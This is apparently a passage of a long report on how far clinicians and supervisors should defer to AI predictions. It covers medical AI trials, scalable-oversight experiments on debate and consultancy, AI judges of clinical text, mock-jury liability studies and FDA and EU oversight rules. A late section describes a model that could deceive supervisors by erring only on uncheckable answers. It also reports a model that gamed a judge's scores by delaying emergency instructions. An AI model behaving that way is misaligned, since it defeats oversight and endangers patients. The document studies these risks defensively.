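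Changes to the original plan are also a reason to trust this trial less. Tsai and colleagues had planned to enrol 84,000 patients at several hospitals and count ejection fractions of 35% or less within 90 days. They changed the cut-off, the period and the sample size, and updated the public registration in October 2024, more than a year after the last patient's ECG. The alerts did not lead to more diagnoses of the most severe cases, with an ejection fraction of 30% or less. Flagged patients with alerts had 15 such diagnoses, and those without alerts had 17.

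Together, the two trials are good evidence that clinicians who get these alerts find more weak hearts. They don't show that the patients live longer or feel better, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show this. In the Taiwanese trial, 4.3% of the alert group and 4.5% of the control group died within 30 days, which is no real difference.

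### A warning that a patient may die

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an ECG trial that found fewer deaths when software warned physicians about high-risk patients. The trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. In one group, the physician got a warning if the software predicted from a patient's ECG that the patient had a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Among patients the software rated high-risk, the hazard ratio was 0.69, meaning that their death rate at any given time was 31% lower than that of similar patients whose physicians got no warning.

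This is the best evidence so far that acting on an unverifiable prediction can save lives. A forecast of death can also do harm if it leads doctors to give up on the patient, but these warnings evidently did no net harm.

The same physicians treated patients in both groups, so the warnings could have diverted attention or intensive-care beds from equally sick patients without a warning. The trial would then overstate what the hospital would gain by switching on the warnings for everyone. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this problem but would need many more patients.

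### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The trial that Ranji cited against the *JAMA* essay tested a language model in ordinary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For half of the officers in the trial, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red light with advice, which they could ignore.

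Within 14 days, 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI had a treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis, compared with 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Adjustment could reverse the comparison because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another supplied 24 control patients and 329 AI patients. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, and its results make a benefit of that size unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

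The officers' use of the advice may be part of the reason. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. This looks like under-reliance, although the panel based its judgements on opinion, not patient outcomes.

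The panel also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. But officers could copy the software's suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's text rather than a change in care.

Telling the officers to follow the advice more often might not help. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when an earlier system was running in 16 Kenyan clinics. It found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the records reviewed. They ignored a good deal of sound advice but still adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations.

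### Four arms

A trial could compare four ways of handling a model's predictions:

| Arm | What settles a disagreement | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | Nothing, as the clinician never sees the prediction | Control groups of the trials above |
| Clinician with model | The clinician's judgement | MASAI, EAGLE, the Taiwanese hospital and the Kenyan clinics |
| Model alone | The model | Calculations from trials and paired studies |
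| Model, with override only after a test | The test result | Calculations from MASAI |

Most trials have compared the first two arms, which shows whether a hospital should adopt the model. Comparing the second arm with the last two shows whether clinicians should be free to overrule it.

The nearest thing to evidence on AI used alone comes from breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports a Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, in which AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. But the AI and the radiologists read the same women's mammograms, and two radiologists discussed suspicious cases before any recall. Because no woman's care depended on the AI alone, the "AI alone" result is a calculation of what the AI would have contributed.

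Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 30,464 in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, about one for every 5,000 mammograms. If Transpara had cleared these women by itself, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings, and six of the group's 244 detected cancers would have been missed. The AI group would still have had 35 more cancers detected than the control group, instead of 41. However, the radiologists knew that the scores were low and may have looked less carefully, so they may have missed other cancers among these women.

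In the fourth arm, a clinician may overrule the model only with new evidence. For mammograms, this would mean recalling every woman above a certain score, an option Lång and colleagues mention, and letting the radiologist clear her after further imaging or a biopsy. Recalling all 490 women marked as extra high risk would have added 301 recalls. Even if none of those 301 women had cancer, 28% of the recalls in this category would have found it, compared with 25% of all recalls in the control group. But that 28% comes entirely from the 136 cancers that radiologists had already recognised. The decision whether to recall everyone in this category should depend on how many of the other 301 women have cancer, which only a trial with this arm would measure.

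For the ECG software, every flagged patient in the fourth arm would get a scan. Based on EAGLE's figures, this would double the number of scans among flagged patients.

### Randomising the rule for disagreements

These trials all randomise patients or clinicians to a whole way of working. A more direct test of deference would randomise only the disagreements. It could use a tool like the one for detecting blood clots on lung scans, where following the AI, following the radiologist and ordering another test are three different things:

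1. The radiologist reads the scan and records an answer before seeing the AI's.
2. If the two agree, the patient gets the usual care. The researchers still follow a random sample of these patients to look for shared errors.
3. If they disagree, a computer assigns the patient at random to one of three rules. Under the first, the radiologist sees the AI's answer and decides. Under the second, the AI's answer stands. Under the third, a further test decides, such as a repeat scan.
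4. Doctors may break the assigned rule in an emergency, but the analysis keeps each patient under the rule that chance assigned. Otherwise the sickest patients could drift from one group to another and spoil the comparison.
5. People who don't know the rule record every patient's clots, major bleeds and deaths over the next three months.

The researchers would analyse the two kinds of disagreement separately. Deferring to the AI risks needless bleeding from blood thinners when only the AI reports a clot, but it risks leaving a dangerous clot untreated when only the radiologist reports one. An ethics committee might well refuse to allow deferral to the AI in the second group until the trial had some results from the first.

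Patients on whom the radiologist and the AI agree get the same treatment under every rule, so randomising them only adds noise. Suppose one scan in ten produces a disagreement, and the better of two rules would cut serious outcomes among those patients from 10% to 7%. A trial would need about 1,350 disagreements under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and hospitals would have to read about 27,000 scans to find those 2,700 disagreements. A trial that randomised every patient would need about 310,000 patients, assuming that 10% of those without a disagreement also had serious outcomes. Testing the third rule as well would take another 1,350 disagreements.

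The smaller trial would not show whether radiologists read less carefully in step 1 because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. Any such effect would occur under all three rules, so comparing the rules wouldn't reveal it. Detecting it would still require a comparison with radiologists who have no AI.

### Sample size, rare harms and updates

Showing that a policy is not much worse can take even more patients than showing that it is better. If the two policies were equal and interval cancers occurred at MASAI's rate, a trial would need over half a million women to have an 80% chance of showing that the new policy was within the 20% margin.

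Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. In the trial of disagreements, a rule that caused one extra death per 1,000 patients would cause one or two among 1,350, and nobody could distinguish these from the deaths that would have happened anyway. Hospitals that adopt a rule after a successful trial would therefore have to keep counting harms to patients.

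By the time a trial's results appear, clinicians may be using a different model. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its final results appeared nearly five years later. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and far stronger models were available when its results came out in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their findings apply to one version at one time. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that wouldn't help much if clinical officers still followed only a fifth of the red alerts in full.

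Lång and colleagues planned for software updates by storing MASAI's mammograms, so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This can show whether a new version would have given higher scores to the women who later had interval cancers, but not how radiologists would have responded to those scores. In a trial of disagreements, the researchers could run the old and new versions on the same scans and count how many disagreements the update creates or removes. If there are few such changes, they can reasonably combine the results from both versions.

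A hospital that approves updates by non-inferiority should compare each new version with the original standard, not with the version it replaces. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, with a margin of 20%, three successive updates could all pass and together allow 73% more interval cancers than the original standard.

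## Experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors

In all the trials of screening and heart software, researchers could count cancers, scan results or deaths. Researchers who study scalable oversight want methods of supervision that work even when nobody will ever find out the right answer. To test a method, they still need questions with known answers, so they hide the answers from the supervisor and measure how well the supervisor does with the model's help.

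### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, places a model between two groups of people. Non-experts, who couldn't do the task alone, supervise the model using the method being tested. Experts take no part until they score the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the measure of success is how close the non-experts' supervision comes to the experts'. In a medical version, members of the public might question a chatbot about surgery and give final answers, which surgeons would mark.

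In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can point out the flaws. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer to the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, including a clinician with one AI tool, is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

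In the usual form of consultancy, researchers make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always defers then scores 50%, which is a low baseline for other methods. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers also scores 75%, and a method of supervision has to beat that score to be worth using.

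*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early experiments. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who answered exam and reading questions while chatting with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges. When the main model chose its own side, adding an opponent had no consistent effect on overall accuracy, because it helped the judges when the main model was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

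### People told that the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, using open consultancy. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. They estimated the answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked without using outside sources, and then answered again. Half first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

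Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer it gave. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 103 of the 576 it got right, so overriding the model lost them more correct answers than it gained.

Even the 72 successes were partly due to luck. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, and the participant may simply have followed it. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining several of its replies.

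Participants who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the arguments clearly helped on questions the model had got wrong (P < 0.001). They also made people less inclined to follow the model in general, and because the model was usually right, participants' stated probabilities became less accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on wrong answers, so somebody should repeat it. Such arguments would be easy to try in a hospital, where a doctor could ask a language model to argue against its own diagnosis before she decides.

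In Study 2, supervisors had more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right three-quarters of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also got six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Those with this guidance scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. The guidance seemed to do slight harm in the first wave of participants, but the effect disappeared in a second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each right answer. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions would help a non-expert.

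Most worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching online, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If GPT-4 states four correct facts about an operation but draws the wrong conclusion from them, a search will confirm the four facts. This explanation is plausible, but the easiest web pages to find may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong, and those pages would mislead even people who had never seen its answer.

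Ten people did the research without any AI and also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the average could easily be several points off. Still, there is no sign that seeing an answer from a model with 75% accuracy added anything to 20 minutes of searching.

A clinician who looks up an AI's diagnosis could make the same mistake, since most of what she reads will fit a plausible diagnosis. An ultrasound scan is a better check because it can confirm or contradict the diagnosis, whatever she expects.

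### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment outperformed the model they consulted, so Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out how. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations should have led to right answers more often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people were answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

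An invented example shows how well this can work. Out of 100 questions with two possible answers, a person knows 30 and would have to guess the other 70, so she scores about 65 alone. The model is right on 70, including 20 of those she knows and 50 of those she doesn't. If she answers her 30 and defers on the rest, she scores 80 without judging whether the model is right. Once a newer model also answers her 30 correctly, it scores 80 by itself, and her answers no longer improve the result.

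The message counts only weakly support this explanation, since people probably ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong anyway. On the reading questions, conversation length was not linked to success. Still, a team can beat its model without being able to supervise it. This kind of gain is useful to a hospital while it lasts, but it doesn't help a cardiologist who sees nothing in an ECG, because there are no cases she can answer on her own.

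Recchia and colleagues conclude that researchers should test whether a supervision method beats simple deference, and whether it still does as questions get harder and models improve. As of 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges working with a modern frontier model did better under any such method than under open consultancy.

### Debate in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people judge claims about little-known science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims assigned by the researchers. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single consultant left it at about 50%. Debate helped some weaker AI judges and made others worse, so the title's claim about them is also fair.

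The gain for people is less impressive than it sounds, because the debate group started below the level of guessing and finished not far above it. GPT-5.2, one of the model judges, answered 84.9% of its questions correctly before reading any debate. Carro and colleagues didn't test deference, but people who accepted GPT-5.2's answers would probably have done much better than those who read the debates. Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant for situations in which nobody knows whether a model deserves deference. That is a reasonable aim, but an accuracy of 57.6% is far too low to achieve it.

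Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the fairer comparison with open consultancy, though only with AI judges. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five sets of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two sets, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

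Elasky and colleagues note that five sets are too few to establish a rule, but a hospital could check whether their condition holds. Before buying a second model to criticise the first one's treatment plans, it could measure whether the critic spots bad plans better than the hospital's physicians do, and whether the physicians then verify the criticism.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) looked only at questions where one of two models was right and the other wrong. In 10 of 12 conditions, an AI judge did better when the two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. But the better model in each pair was right on 60% to 70% of these questions. In one comparison, the judge was right about 58% of the time with the best method, so always following the better model would have been more accurate.

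### Physicians reviewing an AI's consultation

Medicine already has a form of supervision in which a senior clinician signs off a junior's plan. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted it for g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE. In the Boston clinic, AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses, and the physician who had watched the conversation corrected any errors straight afterwards, as Brodeur and colleagues describe. With g-AMIE, patients should hear no diagnosis or personal advice until a physician has approved it, and the physician can do that later:

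1. g-AMIE questions the patient by text. A second AI agent screens each message and rewrites any that contains personal medical advice.
2. g-AMIE writes a note with the patient's history, the findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary-care physician reads the conversation, edits the note and the draft message where needed, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

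In the test, actors played 60 invented patients. They consulted g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians reviewed and edited the notes without knowing their source. Other physicians, who had the correct answers, rated the notes before and after the edits.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
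|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis right, as graded by AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The fourth row compares review with deference, because the unedited note is what the patient would have received if the physician had approved it without changes. For g-AMIE, the edits improved the diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13, so the physicians would have done better on diagnosis by approving the notes unedited.

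The physicians' edits helped more elsewhere, improving the follow-up plans and consistently correcting details that g-AMIE had got wrong. In one case, g-AMIE missed that a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Catching an error like that does little to improve the rating of the diagnoses if the final list stays the same. However, the raters thought the physicians had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, so a physician's approval was not a strong guarantee.

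Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Good notes have more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewing physicians had no training in the task and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note contains. The early-career clinicians had to take a history without giving advice, which is unnatural for a doctor, so the study probably underestimates them. The patients were actors typing from a script. All the authors work for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but this is an advantage only if the review is good enough.

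### AI judges of clinical text

Physicians can't review everything that AI writes. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, report that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore use language models as judges to score other models' text, and the main argument for these judges is speed. *Artificial Authority* describes a judge that scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. The judge's agreement with physicians was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

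Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested whether a language model judge would lead to the same decisions as a panel of experts. They used six open-weight models and German texts from one hospital. When one of the best-performing judges replaced the experts, the preferred discharge summary changed in 41.7% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 58.4%). The experts preferred the human-written summary 84.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the judge. In some of the changed comparisons, the judge may only have broken a tie, because the experts declared a tie in 8.0% of comparisons and the judge never did.

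Measuring agreement with experts can't show whether the AI judges or the experts were wrong. Pakull and colleagues also showed the judges each pair of summaries in both orders. Depending on the model, the judge reversed its preference in 17% to 34% of cases when the order changed. At least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, whatever the experts think. Supervisors can run this check even when they have no reference standard.

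The most sensitive judge missed 10% of the errors that experts had marked as serious in letters to patients, and it raised many false alarms. That could be good enough to decide which letters a clinician reads first, but not to release letters that no clinician has read.

High agreement can hide worse failures. If five of 100 notes are unsafe and an AI judge rates all 100 safe, it agrees with clinicians 95% of the time but misses all five unsafe notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation in children's medicine in which AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. They also cite a study in which judges were little better than chance at detecting that a fact was missing from a note. Such a judge could approve a note that omits an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If developers keep whichever version of the software scores highest,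 such omissions may become more common while the scores improve.

### What carries over between medicine and AI supervision

When a good test exists and the patient can wait, a hospital should rely on the test. It can check an AI's ECG warning with an ultrasound, for example. But someone supervising an AI system's plan for a company or a government may never learn whether the rejected alternative would have worked better. Debate is an attempt to find the truth from arguments alone when there is nothing else to consult.

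In medicine, too, human review of an AI's output should do better than simple deference to the AI. A hospital that wants physicians to review an AI's plans should compare the plans before and after review, as Vedadi and colleagues did, and not just count how many the physicians approved. It should also report the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong, because Study 1's clearest benefit would not have shown up in the overall average.

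Supervisors of a general AI system could borrow methods from medicine to build a track record for it. They could record the system's predictions before anyone acts on them, choosing questions whose answers will later become known, such as whether an experiment will succeed. They could also check a random sample of the answers they agree with, to avoid the verification bias that distorts studies of medical tests.

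A track record is much less reassuring if the model might mislead its supervisors on purpose. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 answers are wrong. If the errors fall at random, a supervisor who checks 500 answers will find about five of them. But if the model can tell which answers she can check, and gives wrong answers only where she can't, she will find none, and the clean record will be no evidence about the answers she can't check. Choosing the sample at random after the model has answered prevents this, but only for questions that somebody could check in principle. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions, which worked for many of their participants, would probably also fail against a competent deceiver.

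An ECG classifier can't behave this way, but it is less clear whether medical language models can. A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots without intending to deceive. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, the scoring let a model delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding other advice. By physicians' criteria that were not used in training, its answers were less appropriate after training than before.

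## Mock-jury studies and the rules on human oversight

A clinician who rejects a model's warning may later have to defend that decision in court. In an American malpractice case, the patient's side must show that the doctor had a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the injury. Juries usually decide whether the doctor met the duty, after hearing expert witnesses from both sides. Few precedents show how juries treat a doctor who disagreed with AI, so researchers have described invented cases to members of the public and asked them to judge the doctor.

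### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Bernstein and colleagues published two such experiments in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, with more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Both cases involved a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a CT scan. In the first, it was a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the second, it was lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the AI had flagged the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

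Bettelheim reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) that when the AI had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the plaintiff in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bernstein told Brown University that missing an abnormality that AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

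A flag makes a miss harder to excuse because it gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But the participants also knew that this flag was correct, and the radiologist didn't. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on a similar problem in ordinary malpractice cases. Lay jurors are reluctant to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality that they can see themselves once somebody points it out. If an AI correctly flagged the abnormality, the plaintiff's lawyer can cite the flag as well.

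Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. That is reasonable up to a point, since dismissing a flag looks less careless if many flags are false alarms. But jurors who know the error rate can also excuse too much. Most of the ECG software's flags were false alarms, and they still justified an ultrasound. Jurors would need to know how much of a burden a further test would have been for the patient, as well as how often the AI is wrong.

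### The incentive to order another test

Suppose an AI flags 100 scans on which a radiologist sees nothing, and five of the patients have the disease. If she dismisses all the flags, she is right 95 times, but a jury will hear only about the other five. If she orders another test for everyone, 95 healthy patients bear the cost and worry, but she is much less likely to be sued.

With the invented harms used earlier, testing was worthwhile only above a risk of 7.5%, so these 100 patients are better off without the test. Suppose, however, that the radiologist bears only a tenth of the test's burden of 0.3 units, and that a missed disease brings her 2 units of expected legal harm. She is then better off ordering a test whenever the risk is above 0.03/2, or 1.5%. The model's accuracy still matters to her, but even a very poor model can meet that threshold.

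Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. His colleague Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety, discomfort and further tests.

Jurors may also treat the radiologist's agreement with the AI as a sign that she was careful, even if both tend to miss the same faint bleeds. In that case, their agreement is only weak evidence that the patient has no bleed.

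Using AI need not increase a radiologist's legal risk, because it may also reduce the number of patients she harms. In an invented example, suppose that radiologists without AI miss 100 bleeds and would lose 55 of the resulting lawsuits. With AI, they would lose 73% of the lawsuits over bleeds that the AI had flagged. If AI cut their misses to 75 or fewer, they would lose fewer cases overall, even if it had flagged every bleed they still missed.

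### Looking twice

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same research group tested whether reading the scan twice would protect the radiologist. The 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read it once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

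If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 22-point difference is roughly 11 points either way, so the effect is probably real. The study can't show what caused the difference, because the second version added both an extra reading and an independent first opinion.

Reading the scan twice may well help a radiologist find a bleed that can be seen on it, but rereading an ECG won't show a cardiologist that a heart is weak. Jurors who reward visible effort might more readily forgive a cardiologist who reread the ECG than one who read it once, even though the patient would go without the ultrasound she needed in both cases.

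### Advice about treatment

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI when it recommends unusual treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this concern on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

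Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

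| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects the standard dose gives the nonstandard one, so the first two rows differ in both the dose given and whether the AI recommended it. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. Among US adults, an AI recommendation for the dose given raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points. These effects nearly cancel out when the AI recommends a nonstandard dose. Among German physicians, the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose and 0.24 for the standard one,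 but only 248 physicians took part.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice are equivalent. This is fair for US adults, whose results are consistent with accepting having an advantage of at most about a third of a point. For German physicians, the advantage could be as large as 0.67 points, close to the 0.71 that separated accepting from rejecting standard advice in the US. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that following nonstandard AI advice carries no special legal danger than that accepting and rejecting it are equally safe for doctors.

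### From a survey to a courtroom

These studies are weak evidence about what courts will do, because participants read a short description alone, while a real jury hears competing experts, sees the images, receives instructions from a judge and argues about the verdict. The radiologist's expert could explain hindsight bias or the AI's false alarms, and the patient's expert could explain how little another scan would have cost.

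The percentages also don't measure the chance of losing a trial. If twelve people who thought like the participants in the double-checking study formed a jury, a majority would initially side with the patient about 95% of the time when the radiologist looked once and 47% when she looked twice. If juries followed their initial majority, the difference would therefore be larger than in the survey, though good expert testimony could shrink it.

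Most malpractice cases settle out of court, based partly on what insurers and lawyers think a jury would do. Mock-jury results could influence those settlements, and the advice hospitals give their doctors, even if they predict verdicts badly. Real cases involving AI may come soon. Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, show that the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, compared with eight years for CT and four for MRI.

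### The FDA's independent-review test

Regulators have also had to decide what a clinician should be able to check. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on January 29, replaced one from January 6.

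The CITI Program summarises four criteria that software has to meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The ECG, X-ray and mammography models fail the first criterion, so the independent-review test matters mainly for software that uses text and records, such as a language model that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to pass this test, the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

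Software for urgent decisions can fail the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers whether a decision is time-critical when applying this criterion, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA hasn't said exactly which decisions are time-critical, but responding to a sepsis alert is an obvious candidate. The National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. However, Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the new guidance more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation.

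A clinician who defers to a prediction she can't check is relying primarily on the software, so software designed for this can hardly qualify for the exemption. Software outside the exemption isn't illegal, but the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. This is sensible, because when the clinician can't check a prediction, somebody else should examine the model's record before she uses it.

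The rule is weaker in how it treats software that passes its test. The test is whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether she will or whether her review would catch mistakes. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had the case files, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. A language model can also give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Such software could look easy to review and escape FDA regulation, even though physicians often miss its errors.

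### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
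- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Nothing on this list requires a clinician to be able to confirm an individual prediction. The ECG software could comply if the cardiologist knows how often its flags prove correct, understands that a flag is not a diagnosis and is free not to act on it. Article 14 doesn't specify when she should decline to act on a flag. It includes a warning about over-reliance on a system but none about under-reliance, which led the endoscopists in the Barrett's study to get many answers wrong.

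Knowing about automation bias also offers only modest protection, since flawed advice misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study despite their training. A hospital would protect patients better by giving its overseers the local disagreement table and a quick way to order a test.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. Applying the same rule to ECG flags would require two cardiologists to confirm something neither can see, and would block correct warnings along with false ones.

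These duties don't yet apply to medical AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU safety laws, including many medical devices, and from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients.

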